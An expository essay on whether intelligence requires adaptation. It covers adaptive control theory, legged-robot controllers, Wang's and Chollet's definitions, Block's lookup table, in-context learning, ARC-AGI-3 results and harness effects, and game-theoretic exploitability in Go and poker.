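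*The quick are the dead* reports that pheasants that were slow to reverse a learned association survived longer in the wild than quick ones. This is only a correlation, and some other difference between the birds could explain it, but it suggests that changing behaviour quickly in response to new evidence isn't always an advantage.

### Robust and adaptive control

Engineers have two ways to control a machine whose properties they don't fully know. In robust control, they design one fixed controller that works well enough for every machine in a stated set. In adaptive control, the controller adjusts its behaviour to how the machine responds. Choosing the compromise crop is like robust control, and following a forecast is like adaptive control.

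A simple system can show when robust control is enough:

dx/dt = ax + bu

Here x is the deviation from where we want the system to be, u is the control action, and a is a positive number. Without control, the deviation grows exponentially. The number b is either +1 or −1 and determines which way the control pushes, like a steering wheel that might be connected in reverse.

Suppose the controller uses the rule u = −kx, where k is a fixed number called the gain. Then dx/dt = (a − bk)x, and the deviation shrinks only if a − bk is negative. If the engineer knows that b is +1 and that a is between 1 and 3, a gain of 4 returns the system to zero in every case, though faster when a is smaller.

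If b could be either +1 or −1, no gain k works for both. With b = +1, k has to be greater than a, and with b = −1, it has to be less than −a. More complicated rules that use only the current value of x can't work either, because when x is positive, u has to be below −ax if b = +1 and above ax if b = −1.

Changing the gain according to a preset timetable doesn't help. If two systems, one with each value of b, start at x₀ and follow the same timetable, whatever helps one harms the other by the same factor. The product of their deviations after a time t is therefore always x₀²e^(2at). This keeps growing, so the two deviations can't both shrink to zero.

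These arguments don't cover every rule, since some nonlinear rules that combine the time with the current state can bring the system close to zero by shaking it rapidly. But none of the simpler rules works as a compromise the way the farmer's crop does.

| What the engineer knows | Does any fixed gain always work? | Adaptive rule that works |
|---|---|---|
| b = +1 and a is between 1 and 3 | Yes, for example k = 4 | Increase k until x settles |
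| b = +1 but a could be any positive number | No | Increase k until x settles |
| b could be +1 or −1 | No | Nussbaum's rule |

In the second row, any fixed gain is too small for some value of a. A controller can avoid this by increasing the gain at a rate of x². The gain then keeps growing as long as there is a deviation, until it is large enough to remove the deviation.

### Nussbaum's rule

The last row of the table is harder, because increasing the gain makes things worse if the controller is pushing the wrong way. The control theorist Stephen Morse conjectured that no smooth adaptive controller could handle every system of this general kind without knowing the sign of b. As *Funnel control of nonlinear systems* (2020) recounts, the mathematician Roger Nussbaum proved him wrong. Nussbaum's rule tries both directions:

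u = N(k) × x, where dk/dt = x²

N is a function of k that swings between positive and negative values, with larger swings as k increases. *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback* (2025) gives k sin √k as an example, and the survey *Funnel control* (2023) gives k² cos k. The number k never decreases, and it increases quickly when the deviation is large. If the controller pushes the wrong way, x grows, so k keeps increasing until N changes sign. If it pushes the right way and hard enough, x shrinks and k almost stops changing.

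To see why this always works, we can multiply both sides of the equation for dx/dt by x. This gives

x × dx/dt = (a + bN(k)) × x² = (a + bN(k)) × dk/dt

Integrating from the start, when x = x₀ and k = 0, gives

x²/2 = x₀²/2 + ak + b × ∫₀ᵏ N(s) ds

The left side can't be negative. But if k grew without bound, the integral's swings in both directions would eventually outweigh the other terms, so the right side would become negative at some point, whether b is +1 or −1. So k must stay bounded. Since k grows at a rate of x², it can settle only if x approaches zero.

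This argument works only if the swings of N grow fast enough. *A survey of modularized backstepping control design approaches to nonlinear ODE systems* (2023) states the exact condition, that the average of N from 0 to k must reach arbitrarily large positive and negative values as k increases. *Funnel control of nonlinear systems* gives the example of k sin k, which swings more and more widely but fails the condition. Its average stays close to −cos k, which lies between −1 and 1, so the term ak can outweigh it.

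Suppose a = 1, the system starts at x = 1, and N(k) = k² cos k. If b = +1, the controller first pushes the wrong way. The deviation rises to 2.3 before the controller pushes hard enough in the right direction, and k settles at about 2.8. If b = −1, the controller first pushes the right way, but too weakly. It then switches to the wrong direction, the deviation rises to 7.1 before the next switch brings it back, and k settles at about 6.1.

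Like the homeostat's search, Nussbaum's rule therefore works only if the system survives the mistakes. Although x is mathematically guaranteed to approach zero eventually, a system such as an aircraft may break up before then. If it breaks whenever x exceeds 5, for example, the rule saves it when b = +1 but destroys it when b = −1.

The survey of backstepping methods also mentions that the rule can't directly compensate for disturbances. If a steady wind pushes on the system, x can't settle at zero, because u would be zero there and nothing would oppose the wind. So k keeps growing, and the controller will eventually start pushing the wrong way again.

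The rule still clearly shows that a system can widen its operating range by adapting when no fixed gain would work. Like the homeostat, the controller adapts even though its rule never changes.

### Walking robots

*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) compared robust and adaptive control on a more realistic problem: walking with the A1, a four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kilograms. The controllers trained in simulation, where ground friction, the load on the robot's back and the strength of its motors all varied. The robust controller learned one way of walking for the whole range of conditions, with no information about which ones it was in.

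The adaptive controller has two parts. During training, the first part receives a summary of the true conditions and learns to walk in a way that suits them. A real robot doesn't have this summary, so the second part learns to estimate it from the last half second of movements and commands. For example, a leg that moves less than expected is evidence about the load or the ground. The estimate changes ten times a second, while the controller sends commands to the joints a hundred times a second.

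The researchers tested the controllers in simulation under conditions slightly more varied than those in training. The conditions could change mid-walk, on average once every 100 simulation steps.

| Controller | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Robust | 62.4% |
| Adaptive | 73.5% |
| Adaptive, with its estimates switched off | 52.1% |
| Given the true conditions | 76.2% |
| Tries to estimate each physical quantity directly | 56.5% |
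| Adapts slowly, using extra practice | 41.7% |

The controller that received the true conditions did 13.8 percentage points better than the robust one. This difference is a rough estimate of the value of perfect information, and the adaptive controller achieved about 80% of that gain. It didn't need exact values for friction or load, only information about how they should affect its walking. Trying to estimate every quantity directly worked less well than ignoring them all.

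In the third row, the adaptive controller scores 11.1 points higher than the robust controller. The difference is 21.4 points if we instead compare it with itself when its estimates are switched off, but that comparison is unfair to non-adaptive control because the controller wasn't designed to work without estimates. The last row shows that adapting too slowly can be worse than not adapting, because the conditions keep changing before the controller catches up.

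To limit damage from falls, Kumar and colleagues didn't test the robust controller on the real robot. They compared the adaptive controller with the manufacturer's controller and with the version whose estimates were switched off, usually in five trials each. With the adaptive controller, the robot could carry up to 12 kilograms, its own weight, with a high success rate. With the estimates switched off and more than 8 kilograms on its back, the robot rarely fell but didn't move forward, so whether it succeeded depends on whether the measure is staying upright or making progress.

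Outdoors, the adaptive robot succeeded in 70% of its attempts to walk down the steps on a hiking trail, although it had never encountered stairs in training. But Kumar and colleagues write that training should cover the situations the robot will encounter later. To that extent, its ability to adapt depends on what its designers anticipated, just as the choice of four o'clock depended on what the installer anticipated.

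More recent methods are designed to reduce this dependence. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) argues that controllers like this one, which estimate conditions from recent movements, struggle with severe disturbances because they have no model that predicts what will happen next. It proposes adapting a trained controller to a particular robot and setting, even if these lie outside the range of training conditions. *PACE* (2026) adds an explicit estimate of the disturbance to the controller of another four-legged robot, the Lite3, and reports that the robot kept walking reliably in real-world conditions that its training hadn't covered.

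### When designers avoid adaptation

In *Is Adaptivity a Core Property of Intelligent Systems?*, ElSaid, Desell and Krutz conclude that the answer depends on the system. They contrast a light that switches on when it detects movement with an imagined humanoid robot that does most of what people do. Adaptation would add little to the light, because the light has only two possible actions and its mistakes do hardly any harm. The robot would need to adapt, because no designer could foresee every situation it would meet.

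They couldn't agree on whether the light was intelligent. Two thought it could be, since it acquires and uses information about the room. The third didn't want to call any system intelligent if it was entirely pre-programmed and never changed its state or behaviour. The disagreement is about the word "intelligent", since all three agreed that adaptation would be of little use to the light.

ElSaid and colleagues also point out that regulations may forbid adaptation in some complex systems, such as autopilots and the software that manages power plants. Inspectors can test a fixed controller and expect the one in service to behave the same way. If the controller can change after the inspection, they also have to consider everything it might learn to do. In an aircraft, this disadvantage of adapting may outweigh a moderate improvement in average performance.

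## Definitions that score learning, and systems that never learn

Several researchers define intelligence in a way that excludes any system that never changes. Under their definitions, a system could do well in every situation it meets and still not be intelligent, because intelligence depends on whether the system gets better at things it couldn't do before.

### Wang's slope

In *Intelligence defined*, part of an online book, Wang contrasts intelligent systems with "instinctive" ones. An instinctive system, such as a sorting program, always gives the same solution to the same problem, while an intelligent system may give a different one later because of what it has experienced since. The change must also serve the system's goals, so a machine that changes only because it wears out doesn't qualify.

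In *Intelligence as adaptation*, Wang imagines a graph of how well a system solves problems over time, and takes the slope of the line as the system's intelligence. An instinctive system's line is horizontal, however high it is. Suppose program A solves 90 problems out of 100 and always will, while program B solves 10 today and 5 more every month. B needs 16 months to catch up with A, but by Wang's measure it is more intelligent from the first day.

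Wang explains that problem-solving tests work better for people than for computers because babies start with similar abilities. What a ten-year-old can do is therefore a good guide to how well the child has learned. A computer's designers may have built in the same ability, and a test at one moment can't show whether they did.

The slope gives odd results when there is little to learn. The learning thermostat improves once, on its second morning in the stone house, and then its performance stays the same. It is more sensible to say that its intelligence is a lasting ability to improve, which would show again if someone moved it to another house, than to say that it was intelligent for one night. But then we can't measure the slope by watching the device in one place.

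Wang also suggests ranking comparable systems. If a system is more intelligent than m out of n others, its degree of intelligence is m/n. A system that beats 6 out of 8 others scores 0.75, which rises to 0.9 if someone adds 12 weaker systems. Wang accepts that this method can't compare two arbitrary systems.

He expects an instinctive system to be more stable and efficient than an adaptive one when the environment never changes, or changes predictably. So he could agree with the installer about which thermostat to buy and still deny that it was the more intelligent one.

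### Chollet's formula

The AI researcher François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, starts from the worry that developers can "buy" skill. If they build in enough knowledge or provide enough practice, a system can become very good at almost any task without being able to cope with anything new. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill:

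I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E)]

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving a task, and ω is the value someone places on reaching it. C is a curriculum, a sequence of practice situations and feedback that gets the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability. The sum is over all such curricula.

The other three quantities are measured relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Priors (P) are the share of this program that the system's initial state already supplies. Experience (E) is the relevant new information the system receives during practice. Generalization difficulty (GD) is the share of the task-solving program that is still missing when the system's initial state is combined with the shortest program that performs perfectly during practice.

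Generalization difficulty (GD) is high when the simplest rule that worked in training fails later. In one of Chollet's examples, a program has to label points on a line. Its training examples are −0.75, labelled "false", and 0.15, labelled "true". The rule "true if above zero" fits both but fails on the next point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right.

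The table compares four imaginary systems on a hypothetical task whose shortest solution is 100 bits long, with ω, θ and p(C) all set to 1.

| System | P | E | GD | GD ÷ (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with 20 bits, learns the other 80 the first time | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Starts with 20 bits, needs everything else twice | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| Starts with 90 bits, learns the other 10 the first time | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 at most | 0.1 at most |
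| Starts with all 100 bits | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The slow learner scores lower because information it failed to absorb counts as experience again when repeated. The systems with more built-in knowledge score lower mainly because GD can't exceed the share that was missing at the start. The installer's thermostat, which belongs in the last row, scores zero for intelligence even though it keeps the house warm perfectly.

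Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, for the same reason that nobody can calculate the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula. The scores also depend on a distinction that Chollet admits is partly subjective. He wants to control for innate knowledge but not for innate ways of learning, which he regards as part of intelligence. An inborn ability to find one's way around a flat surface could count as either.

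He doesn't present his definition as the only correct one, and says its purpose is to guide research. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) takes a similar view, doubting that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient skill acquisition but finding it hard to deny that acquiring skills efficiently is a manifestation of intelligence.

### Weak rules and fast learners

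The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett also treats intelligence as adaptability, and asks which rule a system should learn from past experience when several fit. In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023), he recommends the "weakest" rule, which permits the most ways of behaving. Suppose a gardener's apprentice has watched the gardener water the beds from a green can at six every morning. The rules "empty the green can on each bed at six" and "keep the soil damp" both fit what the apprentice saw. The second permits hoses, evening watering and relying on rain, so it is more likely to remain correct in another garden.

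Bennett proved that if all the larger tasks that might include the one already learned are equally likely, any method that does better than choosing the weakest rule in some tasks does worse in others. In his experiments with binary arithmetic, weak rules generalized between 1.1 and 5 times as often as short ones. This challenges the reliance on Occam's razor in Legg and Hutter's formula, but Bennett's proof depends on its own assumption about which tasks are equally likely.

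In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, propose a simpler measure: how fast a system acquires new skills. They want to replace the goal of artificial general intelligence with that of a system that can adapt to outperform people at anything people can do and learn useful tasks that people can't. They deny that human intelligence is general. Even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is bad at chess by the standards of ordinary computer programs.

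Part of their argument is that if a system divides a fixed amount of energy among endlessly many tasks, each task gets almost nothing. This is a good reason to learn on demand. Suppose there are 1,000 possible jobs, and preparing a system for each takes 10 hours, or 10,000 hours in total. If the system will meet only 30 of them, learning each one when it comes up takes 600 hours, even at 20 hours per job. Adaptation can be worthwhile here even if the designer already knows how to do every job.

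Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that speed is easier to measure than performance, because a list of everything a system should be able to do would never end. But a tester who measures speed still has to choose which tasks the system should learn. Goldfeder and colleagues limit these to tasks with "utility" and leave others to define that word.

Speed alone also can't distinguish learning from built-in knowledge. A system that already has a skill needs no time to acquire it, so it looks like an infinitely fast learner, though it scores zero on Chollet's formula. To avoid mistaking existing skill for fast learning, the tester must know that the task is new to the system, which is often hard to establish for a model trained on much of the internet.

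### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose programmers had stored every sensible typed conversation of up to an hour. Each time a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It could pass as a person for an hour, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster and that its replies showed only the intelligence of its programmers.

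The same trick works for any task of limited length. If a system can receive ten different observations at each step, then a table for 20 steps needs an entry for every possible history, which comes to

10 + 10² + … + 10²⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁰ entries

Writing this table at a billion entries per second would take about 3,500 years. A table for 80 steps would need at least as many entries as there are atoms in the observable universe, by the usual estimates.

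Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't penalise the lookup table, and Wang's slope doesn't exclude it either. If the programmers copy a good learner's behaviour into the table, its capability will rise over time just as the learner's does. Wang's definition excludes the table only because it also requires a system to work with insufficient knowledge and resources, and the table has an answer ready for everything. Chollet's formula gives the table a score of zero, since the table starts with the solution to every task it can perform.

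Someone who judges intelligence only by behaviour can reply that no such machine could exist. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued that passing the Turing test is good evidence of intelligence once we limit the machine's size. If a machine far too small to hold the table converses sensibly for long enough, it must be working out its replies in some more general way. The table is therefore a poor explanation of any real system's success. This doesn't settle whether Block's imaginary machine would be intelligent, since he needed it only to be logically possible.

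### Every learner is a fixed rule

The lookup table also shows that learning and following a fixed rule are compatible. Suppose a learner has an internal state s, which it updates after each observation o and uses to choose an action a:

s_t = U(s_(t−1), o_t) and a_t = A(s_t)

The update rule U and the action rule A don't change. Substituting the first equation into the second again and again gives

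a_t = A(U(… U(U(s_0, o_1), o_2) …, o_t)) = π(o_1, o_2, …, o_t)

So the learner follows a single rule π, fixed before its first observation, that maps each history to an action. If the learner sometimes chooses at random, π gives the probability of each action. If it can rewrite U or A, we can treat them as part of its state and apply the same argument to whatever does the rewriting.

For example, the learning thermostat's rule could be "start at six on the first morning, and if the house is cold at seven, start at four from then on", which the installer could have typed in. The homeostat and the controller with Nussbaum's rule are further examples. Wang accepts the general point, since he writes that an adaptive computer system's initial state and lifelong experience can fully determine its lifelong behaviour.

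Once both sides grant this, following a fixed rule no longer counts against calling a system intelligent, because every system follows one. Two issues remain. One is whether the rule uses evidence about the environment, which is what makes a policy adaptive. We can check this by putting the system in different environments and watching what it does. Block's table is adaptive in this sense, and if no single behavior that ignores this evidence works well enough across the whole range of environments, any system that covers the range must be adaptive too.

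The other issue is where the rule came from, which we can't tell from behaviour. Suppose a program learns chess from a million games, and someone then copies the finished program onto a second computer. The two computers now play identically, but only the first has a history of learning. If intelligence depends on that history, two systems with the same rule can differ in intelligence.

Chollet avoids the puzzle by scoring the learning process instead of the program it produces. This choice is coherent, and useful for a researcher who wants to build better learners. But someone who defines intelligence as operating in more situations for longer can equally well score the finished program, because the program is what operates.

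### Learning with frozen weights

Developers leave a large language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, unchanged during ordinary use. But the model can still pick things up from the text it is given. In 2024, Google gave its Gemini 1.5 Pro model a grammar, a dictionary and about 400 extra sentences with translations for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Google reported that the model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials.

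*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), by Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, reports a cleaner experiment. They trained a small model on many randomly chosen linear functions, froze its weights, and gave it examples from functions it had never seen. Its predictions were about as accurate as those of least squares, the standard method for the problem. The model must have learned the new functions from the examples, because no stored answer could have fitted them.

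Other apparent learning is closer to recognition. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave language models examples of classification tasks with random answers in place of the correct ones. This barely reduced the 12 models' accuracy. The examples seem to have helped the models recognize the task rather than learn how to do it. A year later, *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* reported that bigger models could follow examples with deliberately reversed answers, so they did use the answers when these contradicted what they had learned in training.

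Even recognizing a task counts as using an adaptive policy, since the model acts on evidence about which environment it is in. The system learns if it is defined to include the conversation, but not if it is defined as the weights alone. In 2019, Chollet classed a trained game-playing network as a product of an intelligent system, though he allowed that such a product could have a working memory and adapt to new situations within its task. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which lists him as its benchmark designer, credits models that reason before answering with "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve new problems, although their weights are also frozen.

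Bennett is more sceptical of systems like this. In *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, he compares them to bureaucracies in which only the top level can adapt, and argues that a system can adapt at a high level only if the levels below it are adaptable enough. In a living body, cells and organs adapt, and so do the brain's plans.

A model also loses what it learns in a conversation when the conversation ends, unless someone saves it. People's ordinary judgements suggest that this doesn't rule out intelligence. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new facts or events, but two years later he scored 112 on an IQ test, above the average of 100. The loss matters more for how long a system can operate well. If the learning thermostat lost what it had learned every night, it would do no better in the stone house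 than the plain thermostat set to six.

### What wide competence requires

A system can be competent without learning, but two theorems suggest that a competent system must contain a good deal of information. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that if an agent makes good decisions after many different changes to its environment, and knows what has changed, its choices reveal an approximate causal model of the environment. The model is exact if the choices are always the best possible.

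The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a controller must rely on either a boiler or a stove. The stove keeps the house warm with probability 0.6, and we want to infer the probability that the controller assigns to the boiler doing so. We tell the controller that someone will sabotage the boiler with probability q, and we gradually raise q. If the controller always chooses well and switches to the stove when q reaches 0.25, the boiler must work with probability 0.8 when nobody interferes, because 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Enough tests like this reveal which variables affect which, and how strongly.

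Richens and Everitt assume that no single policy is best after every change. This excludes cases like the installer's thermostat, which needs no model of the house because a four o'clock setting works in both kinds of house. They also assume that the agent's decision affects its payoff directly, without changing the other variables that affect the payoff.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the goals instead of the environment. The agent can see the full state of an environment with fixed rules, and must achieve goals that take many steps. To find out how likely a lever is to open a door, we could let the agent choose between two goals: the lever opens the door at most k times in 100 pulls, or it does so more than k times. The agent's first move shows which goal it has chosen. If its choice changes when k reaches around 30, the probability is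 about 0.3. Goals with more steps give more accurate estimates.

An agent that is good only at goals it can achieve in one step doesn't need such a model, which limits what the theorem shows about simple systems. Neither theorem shows that an agent consults its model when it acts. But the results are stronger than those of Conant and Ashby, who used "model" in a much weaker sense, because here we can recover actual probabilities.

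The earlier paper's title includes the word "learn", but both proofs use only the agent's policy. They would apply whether the agent had learned the model, inherited it through evolution or received it from a designer. We could even extract a model from Block's table. The theorems therefore support the proposal's claim that learning is optional, but they also make the proposal more demanding, because a system can't get a wide range of this kind by being tough.

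### Unfamiliar games

If a system's knowledge can come from anywhere, a test of learning has to use situations that this knowledge doesn't already cover. ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, was designed to do this. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. The player gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and kept most of the games private.

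The foundation's paper sets out the scoring rule. For each level that a system completes,

level score = (actions a typical successful person needed ÷ actions the system needed)², up to a maximum of 115%

The paper's formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a maximum of 132%, but the text gives 115%. A system that needs twice as many actions as a person scores 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1/15 and the fifth 5/15. A system that matches people on the first and third levels, takes twice as many actions on the second, and gets stuck on the fourth scores (1 + 0.5 + 3) ÷ 15, or 30%.

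Squaring penalizes trial and error, as Chollet's definition suggests it should. But the score covers only part of that definition. It counts actions as experience and leaves out how long a system thinks between them. It also doesn't measure priors, which the foundation tries to control by making the games new.

At least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. The best AI system at the release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. The later scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

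| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | September | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | September | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 97.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 100.00% |

The results table has one figure per model for the October and November releases, so those figures may not be comparable with Astra's 62.7%. Some models also score poorly. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, solved 96.5% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% of those in ARC-AGI-2, but scored 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. In the first two tests a system infers a pattern from a few examples, while in the third it has to decide what to try, and skill at one evidently doesn't guarantee skill at the other.

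### One model, two scores

The difference between Astra's two scores comes from the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes in its replies. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations so that they fit in the model's context window.

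ARC Prize had seen a smaller version of this effect before. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the official harness, which according to The Decoder discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of retaining that reasoning and condensing old material. Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first.

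With frozen weights, a model can keep what it learns about a game only in its notes or its retained reasoning, so a harness that discards some of these discards some of the learning. ARC Prize's runs at different levels of reasoning effort show how large the effect is. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". With the Standard harness, it scored 35.2% on that setting and 62.7% on the maximum. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

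The two scores therefore belong to two different systems that share the same weights. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the fair comparison, on the same harness, is 62.7% with 7.8%. The Standard harness is better for ranking models because it treats them all alike. The Provider Adapter seems more relevant to whether a system with frozen weights can learn a new game, since the people in the foundation's tests also kept their memories between moves.

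A harness may add human intelligence to the system. The foundation's paper reports that one harness, which researchers built with a few of the public games in mind, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The Provider Adapter instead uses general features that any developer can switch on and that contain nothing about the games.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could solve the games, but it wrote that this was wrong except for brute-force methods. ARC Prize still doesn't claim that Astra is generally intelligent, because the games have fixed rules, clear endings and no element of chance.

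Some of the early failures may have had little to do with learning. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five text games that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games without the coloured grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level without being given the rules, though it had scored only 0.40% on the official test. This suggests that the visual presentation caused much of the difficulty. But the public games are easier than the private ones, and the text versions couldn't reproduce spatial puzzles. The foundation had concluded that perception wasn't the obstacle, because a model with the right harness could solve some games from the same grids.

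It is also hard to know how new the games still are to the latest models. The foundation believes that developers' training data came to cover the earlier ARC puzzles densely, intentionally or not. Google's Gemini 3 once used the puzzles' standard colour code in its reasoning, although its instructions didn't mention it. Developers could also train a model on thousands of similar games. The model would then appear to learn quickly, even though much of its knowledge would be part of its priors. A score of 100% shows that a system can master these games efficiently, but not how much of that efficiency comes from earlier practice.

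### Children and adults

A common objection to measuring intelligence by learning is that children learn some things faster than adults, yet we don't usually call them more intelligent. A four-year-old who moves abroad often ends up with a better accent than either parent. *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults* (Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which preschoolers were better than adults at discovering that a machine needed two objects together to work. The adults tended to assume that single objects were responsible, even when the evidence suggested otherwise.

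Defenders can reply that adults learn most things faster. Snow and Hoefnagel-Höhle (1978) followed English speakers learning Dutch in the Netherlands and found that teenagers progressed fastest at first and that the youngest children did worst on most tests. An adult will also learn a card game or a bus timetable sooner than a four-year-old. On Wang's account, learning faster might be enough to make the adult more intelligent.

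The reply helps Chollet less, because adults learn quickly partly by using what they already know, and his formula counts prior knowledge against them. If a child and an adult learned a game equally fast, the child would get the higher score. Chollet could accept this result, since he doesn't claim to follow everyday usage, but his definition would do worse on Carnap's requirement of similarity.

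IQ tests avoid the problem by comparing people with others of their own age. Wang mentions the original method, which divided a child's mental age by actual age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. This doesn't work for adults, because their test performance stops rising with age. A typical 40-year-old performs much like a typical 20-year-old on many tests, and would get an IQ of about 50. Adults' scores are now compared with those of their contemporaries, which measures how well they perform relative to other people instead of how fast they are improving.

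Psychologists also distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has built up. Raymond Cattell introduced the distinction in the 1940s, and people usually mean both when they call someone intelligent. Chollet's definition leaves out most of crystallized intelligence. The proposal counts any knowledge that widens a system's range, so it doesn't distinguish a quick learner from a well-prepared system until both meet something new.

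## What changes when the environment contains other players

If a win in rock, paper, scissors scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, a player who picks each move at random with equal probability averages 0 against every opponent. Against an opponent who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25. If the opponent, like the weather, didn't respond to our choices, we could play paper forever. But an opponent who foresees that we'll play paper will play scissors and win every round.

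The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* compares kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. To move the rock, we only need to know things like its mass and the slope of the hill. The person may dodge or fight back, depending on what they expect us to do. Results about passive environments can therefore fail when the environment contains other players, because a policy can change the conditions that made it good.

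### Minimax and exploitability

A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. In 1928, the mathematician John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which says that every zero-sum game with two players and a finite number of moves has a value v:

max over p of [min over q of u(p, q)] = min over q of [max over p of u(p, q)] = v

Here p and q are the two players' policies, which may involve random choices, and u(p, q) is the first player's average payoff. On the left, the first player has to reveal p before the opponent chooses q. On the right, the opponent has to reveal q first. By the theorem, the order makes no difference if both play perfectly. So although a farmer gains a lot from a weather forecast, a player gains no extra payoff from knowing the policy of an opponent who plays perfectly.

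The encyclopedia illustrates such a policy with a fugitive who has to cross a river by one of three bridges. The first is safe, falling rocks kill 10% of those who use the second, and cobras kill 20% of those who use the third. A traveller without enemies should take the safe bridge. But the fugitive's pursuer is waiting with a gun at one of the bridges, and she will choose the safe one if she expects the fugitive to take it. We can calculate the best policy for both the fugitive and the pursuer.

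| Bridge | Chance of surviving if the pursuer is elsewhere | How often the fugitive should use it | How often the pursuer should wait there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 100% | 30% | 40% |
| Rocks | 90% | 33% | 34% |
| Cobras | 80% | 37% | 26% |

With these probabilities, the fugitive survives 60% of the time wherever the pursuer waits. The fugitive uses the cobra bridge most often, although it would be the worst choice if nobody were waiting.

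A policy's exploitability is how far it can fall below the value of the game against the opponent best suited to beat it:

exploitability of p = v − min over q of u(p, q)

In rock, paper, scissors, v is 0. Exploitability is 0 for equal random play, 0.25 for the opponent who favours rock, and 1 for always playing paper. One compromise is to play paper in a fifth of the rounds and choose at random in the rest. On average, we then win 0.05 a round from the opponent who favours rock and can't lose more than 0.2 a round to anyone.

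A policy that beats almost everyone can still be very easy to exploit. In 2023, an amateur Go player, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 out of 15 games against KataGo, a program that plays better than human professionals. He used a tactic that another program had found by playing over a million games against KataGo. A test against ordinary opponents would have missed this weakness, so anyone measuring operating range has to specify whether the opponents can search for weaknesses.

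### A nearly perfect poker player

In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) presented a policy that is almost impossible to exploit for a form of two-player poker. Bet sizes in this game are fixed, but players still face about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points. An extended version, *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017), describes how their program, Cepheus, found the policy by playing against itself. After each pass through the game, it shifted towards the actions that would have worked better. The training took 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 computers.

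Cepheus has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the basic stake) per hand. If the big blind is $10, a perfect opponent would win less than one cent a hand on average. Bowling and colleagues imagine someone who uses the best possible strategy against Cepheus and plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. This person would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of finishing behind.

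Cepheus's policy reacts to the cards and bets in the current hand, but it doesn't adapt to the opponent, so it plays the same way against a champion as against a beginner. This is probably the best evidence that a system can handle a very wide range of situations without adapting, since one fixed policy loses at most a tiny amount to any opponent, for as long as anyone could play. Finding that policy took an enormous amount of learning, but all of it happened before the first match.

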